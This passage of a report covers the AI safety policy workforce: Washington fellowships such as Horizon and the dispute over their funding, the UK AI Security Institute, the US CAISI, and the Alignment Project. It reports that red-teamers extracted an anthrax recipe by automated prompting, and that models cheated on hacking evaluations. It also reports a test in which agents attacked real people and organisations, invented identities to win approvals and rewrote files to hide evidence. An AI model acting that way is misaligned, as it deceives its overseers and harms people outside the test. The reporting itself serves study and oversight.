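Jason Matheny, who founded CSET in 2019, later became head of RAND, a much larger policy research organisation. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House measure due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Officials without technical staff can use a research centre's analysis in this way. But Matheny was describing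 his own organisation's influence, and "informed" could mean anything from making a minor contribution to shaping the whole policy.

Outside researchers can spend months on one question and publish the answer for others to check, but they are seldom present when staff settle the wording of a bill.

GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, also trains newcomers through seasonal fellowships in Britain and Washington. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) introduces 36 fellows who worked there from January to April. Each carried out a research project with an expert supervisor. Some took up subjects that were new to them, and others extended earlier work. The autumn 2025 fellows in Washington followed the same model and chose their own projects, according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). Fellows finish with a piece of research and a wider circle of contacts,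 so the format resembles MATS more than a job in government.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, asks its AI safety fellows for something closer to a finished proposal. Their subjects include how to evaluate frontier models before the government uses them, how to strengthen protection against biological threats, and how to build a workforce that can keep AI systems safe. Clara Langevin announced the 2026 group in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026), where she argues that no single law can cover the risks, so governments need many policies and institutions that complement one another. The announcement came on 26 October 2026, too recently for any of the group's proposals to have been tried. About 3,700 people applied, many more than applied to MATS for that summer, which suggests that policy work is not limited by a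 shortage of interested people.

### A year on Capitol Hill

Travis Moore worked for a Democratic member of the House for six years and found himself "increasingly underwater" whenever a technology question came up. He created TechCongress in response, modelling it on a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Congress for a year. When he researched the idea in 2013 and 2014, people in Washington liked it, but most people in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary for a fellowship.

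By early 2026 TechCongress had placed 140 people in Congress, and 16 more were starting work in the offices of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Applicants need at least two years of full-time work or a recent master's degree or doctorate. They do not need a computer science degree, but all fellows have practical professional experience with technology, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. TechCongress founder Travis Moore says that two-thirds of former fellows have moved into public service or non-profit work.

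The work of two TechCongress fellows shows what a fellow can contribute. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She worked there on a bill to extend broadband to neglected areas and helped to write an antitrust report on digital markets. She later joined the Commerce Department to work on AI policy. Lars Erik Schonander spent his year with the Senate's small business committee, where he helped to draft proposals for renewing a multibillion-dollar programme that turns research into products.

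By their own accounts, both fellows did ordinary staff work on real legislation. Neither the report nor the programme was about AI safety.

### How the Horizon Fellowship works

Horizon, in full the Horizon Institute for Public Service, concentrates on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, came from CSET. Besides Congress and federal agencies, it sends people to think tanks. Its call for 2027 fellows, which Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026) reproduces, offers three levels:

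| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no doctorate | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellow | At least 3 years of relevant work, or a doctorate | 12 months | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years, with extensive leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

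Candidates answer written questions, do interviews, provide references, and complete a short paid work test. They need to know their technology well but don't need policy experience. Past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors.

Accepted applicants train part-time and online from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. They study how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they approach organisations they would like to work for. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview practice. It says that most fellows get several offers and that nearly all find a host.

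During a placement, Horizon pays the fellow's salary and the host directs the work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a non-profit to pay someone who works in a federal agency. The Act also makes such people subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. These chiefly cover financial interests, so a donor who wants a policy for reasons of principle can pay for a fellow without breaking those laws.

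Horizon now counts more than 100 fellows and alumni, up from more than 85 a year earlier, so its cohorts are small. It says more than 90% of alumni have gone on to work full-time in policy or government. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge gives an earlier figure of 100% in its profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Neither figure separates government posts from think tank jobs or accounts for alumni who would have reached Washington by another route.

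The cost of each additional person in policy depends on how many fellows would have got there anyway. A fellow's salary, benefits payment and allowances total up to $153,000 a year. If 90 of every 100 fellows stayed in policy and 50 would have got there without the fellowship, each of the 40 additional people would have cost up to about $380,000, not counting Horizon's spending on staff and training. Much of that money also pays for each fellow's year of work for a public office.

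Horizon has added other programmes alongside the fellowship. A virtual Career Accelerator, which runs from September to May, helps people find internships, jobs or graduate places in AI policy. It offers mentoring, training and up to $100,000 per participant for career development, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). A Rapid Response Fellowship places people who already know government in executive branch posts as quickly as possible.

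### Have Horizon's fellows changed a law?

The closest case is the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in August 2025. While a Horizon fellow was in his office, his staff and Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. Senators then added the act to their version of the annual defence bill.

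The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, but Banks's office did not reply. No public evidence connects the fellow to any particular provision. The timing suggests that the fellow may have had some influence, but a senator who already wanted tighter chip controls would also have had good reason to choose a fellow who knew about them.

Horizon's own profiles of its fellows show that they worked on important questions, but do not identify a decision that would have gone differently without them. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, worked on "supporting export controls". Another, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, studied whether they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

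Congressional staff rarely sign the bills and letters they write, so it is hard to trace what Horizon fellows have contributed. There is therefore no proof for supporters' claims that the program has succeeded or for critics' claims that a donor's money has secured a law.

### What technical recruits lack

Hiring managers for governance jobs told MATS in interviews that many technically strong candidates did not understand how government works. These candidates could not say which agencies exist, what powers a regulator has or how Congress differs from the executive branch. MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about research, so this impression comes from a small group, but former fellows describe the same thing.

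Houed arrived on Capitol Hill knowing "what I saw in the news". She assumed that the loudest politicians had the most power, but power depended more on leadership posts, committee seats and years of service than on good ideas. Schonander had briefed congressional staff for a think tank before his fellowship, and felt odd recommending policies without ever having worked in Congress.

People can learn the list of agencies from a book, but the hiring managers think they have to work with officials to learn when a proposal has a chance, whose objection can stop it, and how to work with an opponent who might support one paragraph of it. The managers also look for people who can explain a technical point in a one-page memo and who will accept part of what they want and come back later for the rest.

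A placement has practical advantages over a policy paper written alone. Someone writing a paper can propose a new licensing agency without finding out which committee would have to approve it, who would pay for it or which existing agency would resist. A fellow in a congressional office meets all these obstacles within weeks, and colleagues who see how well the fellow copes can later give employers a reference.

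Papers are still useful because they can work out the details of a subject before it becomes urgent, which fellows in a busy government office have little time to do. It is probably best to train in research before taking a government placement, because an adviser who doesn't know the subject has little to offer, however well they know how government works.

Hammond's foundation instead teaches AI to people who already understand government, through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. Hammond says technical talent is especially scarce on the right. A related network for more senior policymakers offers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The trips teach policymakers quickly, but they again raise the problem of relying on AI companies for information about their own industry.

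### The dispute over donor-paid staff

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI regulation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had such a fellow working on AI or a related issue (findings summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

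Politico linked the fellows to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this focus would distract Congress from more immediate rules restricting technology companies. Lazzaro went further and described an operation to sway the government "quietly from the inside".

Five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in the previous year, far more than the salaries of a dozen fellows. But a fellow works in the legislator's office, may see drafts and can give advice every day, while a lobbyist visits on behalf of a known client. A small amount of money spent on fellows can therefore have a large influence, and the public may not know who provided it.

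Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*. Zwetsloot made the case for Horizon the following month in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), which presents Horizon as a bridge between policy and new technology.

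Levine's answer addresses direct control but not Horizon's financial dependence on its funders. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, the year of the dispute. A funder can influence the programme without approving individual fellows if it decides each year whether the programme continues.

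Horizon told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows have varied political views, and that hosts decide what fellows work on. It also says it does not select people for their ideology, and its placements give some support to this. By then it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Some fellows had published essays criticising predictions of an AI apocalypse or opposing burdensome regulation.

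A balance between parties is weaker evidence of balance on AI policy, because Republicans and Democrats can both support export controls. Horizon also influences policy by deciding whom to train. Hosts choose freely, but only among applicants who passed Horizon's tests. An office short of money also has a reason to accept an expert it does not have to pay.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says the arrangement is a conflict of interest because "the AI industry" is putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules. That describes the fellow from OpenAI better than the programme as a whole. Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, and the export controls that some fellows worked on limit sales by Nvidia, one of the industry's largest companies. More accurately, a few wealthy donors, some with shares in AI companies,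 have paid for a large part of the expertise that Congress lacks.

It has become harder to see who those donors are. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists 2024 gifts of $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings identify the intermediary, not the original donor. Horizon also makes grants. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, so the fellowships are less independent of one another than they appear.

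Horizon could keep its private funding and still answer much of the criticism by publishing the main donors behind each year's fellows. Hosts could also disclose which bills their fellows worked on.

Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are good on the whole, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on them for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". At Horizon's rate of $153,000 a year, one specialist for each of the 535 members of Congress would cost about $82 million a year. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, estimates that a new technology assessment office would cost nearly $100 million a year. Both sums are tiny in the federal budget. Kosar explains that voters often believe Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

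### From a funding dispute to a campaign issue

In 2023, critics mostly feared that the donor network would protect technology companies from regulation. By 2026 the loudest critics were allies of President Trump, and they accused the same network of trying to hold the companies back. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind demands for stricter rules.

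In September 2026, attacks shifted from Horizon's funders to effective altruism as a whole. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was portraying the movement's supporters as the enemy in an online campaign promoting AI. Official Defense Department accounts posted slogans such as "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Yáñez-Richards (2026) in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

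That month, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers circulated inside the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and cared more about shrimp than about families. In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe the memo as aimed chiefly at Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says he is not a member of the movement. They also quote a Democratic donor, an investor in an AI company, who called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and dangerous.

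Most of this has little to do with whether a non-profit should pay a Senate aide. Whether a fellow believes that AI is dangerous doesn't determine whether their advice is accurate or whether they have a conflict of interest. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that other critics of the administration think the whole campaign is meant to distract people from their growing worries about AI.

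In November 2026, the Harvard Salient, a conservative student paper, published *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, which accuses effective altruist groups of recruiting students and then favouring them for jobs, including some in government bodies that oversee AI. Former members of Harvard's effective altruism club do hold such jobs. That alone does not show favouritism, since people who have studied AI risk for years are likely to apply for jobs in the field and to be well qualified. But the field hires largely through fellowships and personal references, so it should expect the accusation.

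Effective altruism's leaders decided to explain themselves more openly. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, admitted that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" that people can honestly misunderstand them. He saw the attention as an opportunity, and told AFP that the movement was growing again after the damage done by FTX (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

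The November elections changed who will be hiring in Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and lead the Senate by 56 to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales and data centres. These investigations need staff who can tell a good technical answer from an evasive one. Some of the incoming leaders have been lobbying against a special House panel on AI to keep the subject for their own committees. If they succeed, the demand for experts will be spread across many offices instead of one.

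Donor-paid staff will be only one source of private influence on the new Congress. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI safety rules, and the Anthropic-aligned Public First Action had together spent $52.6 million on safe seats alone, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. That is more than four times what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023.

Horizon's next fellows will look for hosts in April and May 2027. In Congress, Democratic committee leaders will have new investigations to staff. Fellows who want to work in a federal agency will have to persuade the administration to take them, and its allies have spent months attacking the movement that funded Horizon's launch.

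## The UK AI Security Institute: researchers inside government

The British government employs AI researchers directly instead of asking donors to provide them. They work at the AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the Cabinet Office that tests the most capable AI models, often before release, and advises ministers on the risks. The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot approve or ban models.

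### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalls learning that the pace of AI development "was surprising even to them", according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. In June 2023 he launched the Frontier AI Taskforce to build a research team inside government. In November he announced its permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit, which also led to the International AI Safety Report.

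Critics expected the institute to slow innovation or repeat work that companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not write effective rules for AI until they understood it better.

The Taskforce had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. In its progress reports, the AI Security Institute said it added 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. By 2026 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, strategy and operations teams. The New York Times reported a total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which is probably too low if the institute's own figure is right. A hundred technical staff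 would equal about a sixth of the 604 technical FTEs that Stephen McAleese counted worldwide in 2025.

The institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits, but it pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. It calls itself "a startup in the government" and recruits from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Some recruits describe the job as a "tour of duty", so they may never have planned a civil service career. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest, and so missed most of the company's rise in value from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $1.5 trillion.

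The institute has a budget of £66 million per financial year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The budget is at most £660,000 per technical employee, but it also pays for computing, grants and other staff. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover almost two more years at the existing rate.

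### What the testers do

The institute's red team tries to make models break their own rules. In one session, four researchers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of varied prompts until it produced a recipe. The team needed only about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says companies receive the results, try to fix the problem and report back.

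Other teams measure what models can do without restraints, for example in biology or hacking. They also study whether a model can detect that it is being tested, whether it would sabotage safety research and how well it can change people's political opinions. The institute gives away much of its testing software, including Inspect, a toolkit for evaluating language models.

Test scores can misstate a model's ability. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts. Testers can also understate a model's ability by giving it too little computing time.

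### Mythos, from access to advice

The institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows how a test can reach ministers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly, because the company feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. Anthropic gave the institute early access, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. No other government body outside the United States received early access.

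The researchers began with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of these challenges tests only a few skills, but a real attack requires many steps in a row, so the institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Mythos captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

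Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60%. But Mythos had clearly crossed a threshold, because no earlier model had captured the network even once.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to their network, but the institute could not say whether the model would defeat strong defences. Mythos also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial controls.

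The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they reported that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model the institute had assessed before. They asked company boards to discuss the threat and adopt Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections.

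The ministers were less careful than the researchers. They did not explain that the simulated network had no defenders. They also wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. The institute's published trend covers only the length of task that models can complete on their own in one set of hacking tests. That length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubled every eight months, and eightfold if it doubled every four.

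The faster rate was also uncertain. The institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the February trend, but this might have been a one-time jump. The ministers' advice was still sound, because security updates and access controls protect the kind of weak systems that Mythos had beaten.

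Companies can use the institute's results to fix their models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Anthropic's system card (safety document) for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the institute found. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 does too. These entries are good evidence that outside testing finds faults the companies missed, though each company decides how thoroughly to fix them.

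A newer version of Mythos later completed all the institute's attack simulations. The institute was already planning harder networks with defenders who monitor and respond, because a test is no longer useful for comparing the leading models once they all pass it.

A state laboratory that tests dangerous systems needs containment at least as good as it expects from the companies, because testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In the summer of 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In what appears to be the same incident, Eastern Eye reported that Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. On 1 October the institute described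 the security changes it had made and admitted that work remained.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department, DSIT, announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

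The government explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with discrimination through other programmes (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He also said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The founding document partly supports that claim, since it included both safety and security in the institute's remit.

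Kyle kept the risk that most worried the field's founders within the institute's remit. He told Parliament that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute still studies whether models can escape human control, copy themselves or carry out AI research. It also created the Alignment Project, which funds outside research.

The change therefore affected the institute's public purpose more than its technical work, but it made the division between AI safety and AI ethics official by leaving discrimination to other parts of government. Some harms fit neither category neatly. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister replied that many of these images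 were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Testing before release cannot replace that enforcement, especially when the tester cannot delay the release.

### The American institute

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under an executive order by President Joe Biden. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to work together, and that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

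In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News' *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that he said national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for national security risks under voluntary agreements. It would also help companies write voluntary standards, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and oppose what the administration considered excessive regulation abroad. Unlike Kyle, who had narrowed the British institute's emphasis, Lutnick gave the American one the additional job of promoting its country's AI industry.

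The American centre is far smaller. Congress gave it $10 million in each of three successive fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In 2026 it could also spend about $5 million from a government loan. The British institute's £66 million, or about $88 million, is nearly nine times the American total without the loan and nearly six times the total with it. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. If the British total is between 100 and 150, the American centre has fewer than 50 people.

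The centre has had problems with leadership as well as money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. It did so after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of the parent agency took over as acting director.

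In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The following month, the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on its website. The centre had also tested a new Anthropic model days before Washington restricted access to Mythos and Fable, but its findings seem to have had little effect on that decision. Transformer attributes it mainly to a struggle between presidential advisers, ministers and business leaders.

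By November the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that political advisers could change or suppress inconvenient findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because being close to the president makes it easier for the centre to be heard but also easier for the White House to control its advice.

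A bill before Congress would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but the companies could still ignore its results.

### Can governments keep their researchers?

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government AI institutes have had "a hard time keeping and retaining staff". The pay gap makes this plausible. According to the New York Times, many of the British institute's workers gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. A $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's normal pay ceiling. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told Congress that the US government struggles to hire testers because companies pay them much more.

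The American evidence supports Berger better than the British evidence does. The US centre has lost staff as well as two directors in 2026, although politics explains Burns's removal better than pay does. In Britain the technical team grew from 14 people to more than 100 in about three years, but growth does not measure retention. A team that grows from 30 to 100 may have hired 70 people and lost none, or hired 130 and lost 60. A proper test would count how many of the people hired in a given year remained two years later.

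Britain's institute has also changed directors. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director in September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as a sign of closer ties with intelligence agencies. Within a year, Henry de Zoete had replaced Beaumont. By November 2026, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell shared the title of director, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

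Some people who leave the institute stay in government. Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September 2026 and also advises the taskforce. Such moves bring technical knowledge closer to decision-makers.

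Geoffrey Irving's case fits Berger's view less well. Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Berger expects philanthropy to train people whom governments can hire later, but here it funds an organisation led by someone the government had already hired. Irving may achieve more there, but a funder worried about retention should still consider whether its grants draw senior people out of public service.

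Reorganisation may also drive people away. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them without good reason, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister, which may partly make up for the disruption.

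Short stays can be useful if staff bring recent knowledge from companies and leave behind tests that others can run. They are more harmful among managers, whose successors must rebuild relationships with officials and developers. They also raise doubts about independence, because a tester may hope to work next for the company whose model they are testing.

### Expertise without legal powers

Supporters can reasonably call the institute the field's strongest achievement in government. Mint's *AI oversight* argues that Britain has already built the watchdog that American technology leaders say they want. Several other countries have founded similar bodies, and Leung met Australian leaders in 2025, the year before Australia opened its own. The institute has more technical staff than any fellowship could place in one office. It also tests a company's claims on the model itself, which an adviser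 with a policy paper cannot do.

The institute's weakness is that it needs permission to access models. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, and the institute told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had that model.

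The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Despite three years of technical success, the institute depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

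The companies' cooperation has limits too. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, though the institute claims "privileged access" to developers' methods. The institute also keeps much of its research private. It makes sense to keep a working attack on a model secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the testers are too gentle with companies whose goodwill they need. The vulnerabilities the institute has published suggest that it is not simply protecting the companies, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all supported its research fund, which adds another tie to the firms it tests.

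British ministers have so far preferred not to give the institute statutory powers. Asked about such powers, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can inspect, better than a general model that can attack computers before any British business has bought it. In September 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

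Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, and to disclose how they trained them. This would help most with a company that wanted to sell in Britain but avoid scrutiny there. However, a company might launch elsewhere first, and it might volunteer less information to a regulator than to a research partner. A British law also could not make the US government allow an American company to hand over a model. Britain would need an agreement with the United States that protects the institute's access when a new model is most sensitive.

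## The Alignment Project: public money for basic research

The UK AI Security Institute is best known for testing existing models. Through a fund called the Alignment Project, it also pays outside researchers to work out how people could keep much more capable systems under control. In 2014, MIRI argued for starting this kind of theoretical work early, but it was privately funded and had few professors. The Alignment Project has government backing and recruits mainly from other disciplines.

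### How the fund works

The institute opened the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to more than £27 million, and the UK government had announced grants to about 60 projects in eight countries. If all the money went to those projects, they received an average of about £450,000 each.

The British, Canadian and Australian AI institutes all contribute to the fund, as do two other British public bodies. Its backers also include companies such as Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and charities such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so although the fund is publicly managed, a substantial share of its money is private.

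OpenAI said that theoretical work from outside the company would matter most if today's dominant methods stop working on more capable systems. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI also said its grant would not influence which projects the institute chose. A government body is a better judge of such projects than a company that chooses its own critics, but an institute that hopes for a second donation may hesitate to fund work that would embarrass the donor.

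*The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It also offers recipients computing power, credits for using commercial models, and an alignment researcher from the institute to discuss ideas with. At the launch, DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits was available. Private investors can back projects that might become companies.

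The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. They shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice. Fewer than 8% of all applicants won a grant, but 59% of those on the shortlist did, so the first stage eliminated most applicants. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. If staff kept to it, they had little time to recognise an unusual idea from an unknown applicant.

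### Bringing in other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute attracted specialists by dividing *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* into subjects they already knew, such as information theory. An economist can begin with a question about incentives, without first reading years of forum posts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had recruited machine-learning students in a similar way nine years earlier. The Alignment Project's agenda deliberately concentrates on areas that the institute thinks the safety community underrates.

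Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people with different aims and information to a desired result. They are using their grant to study which rules would keep an AI system both useful and safe. One of their subjects is memory. Developers can influence an AI system's behaviour by making it forget what it has learned, which they could not do with a person.

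Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but researchers cannot predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing one whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from solutions that look good but hide bad behaviour.

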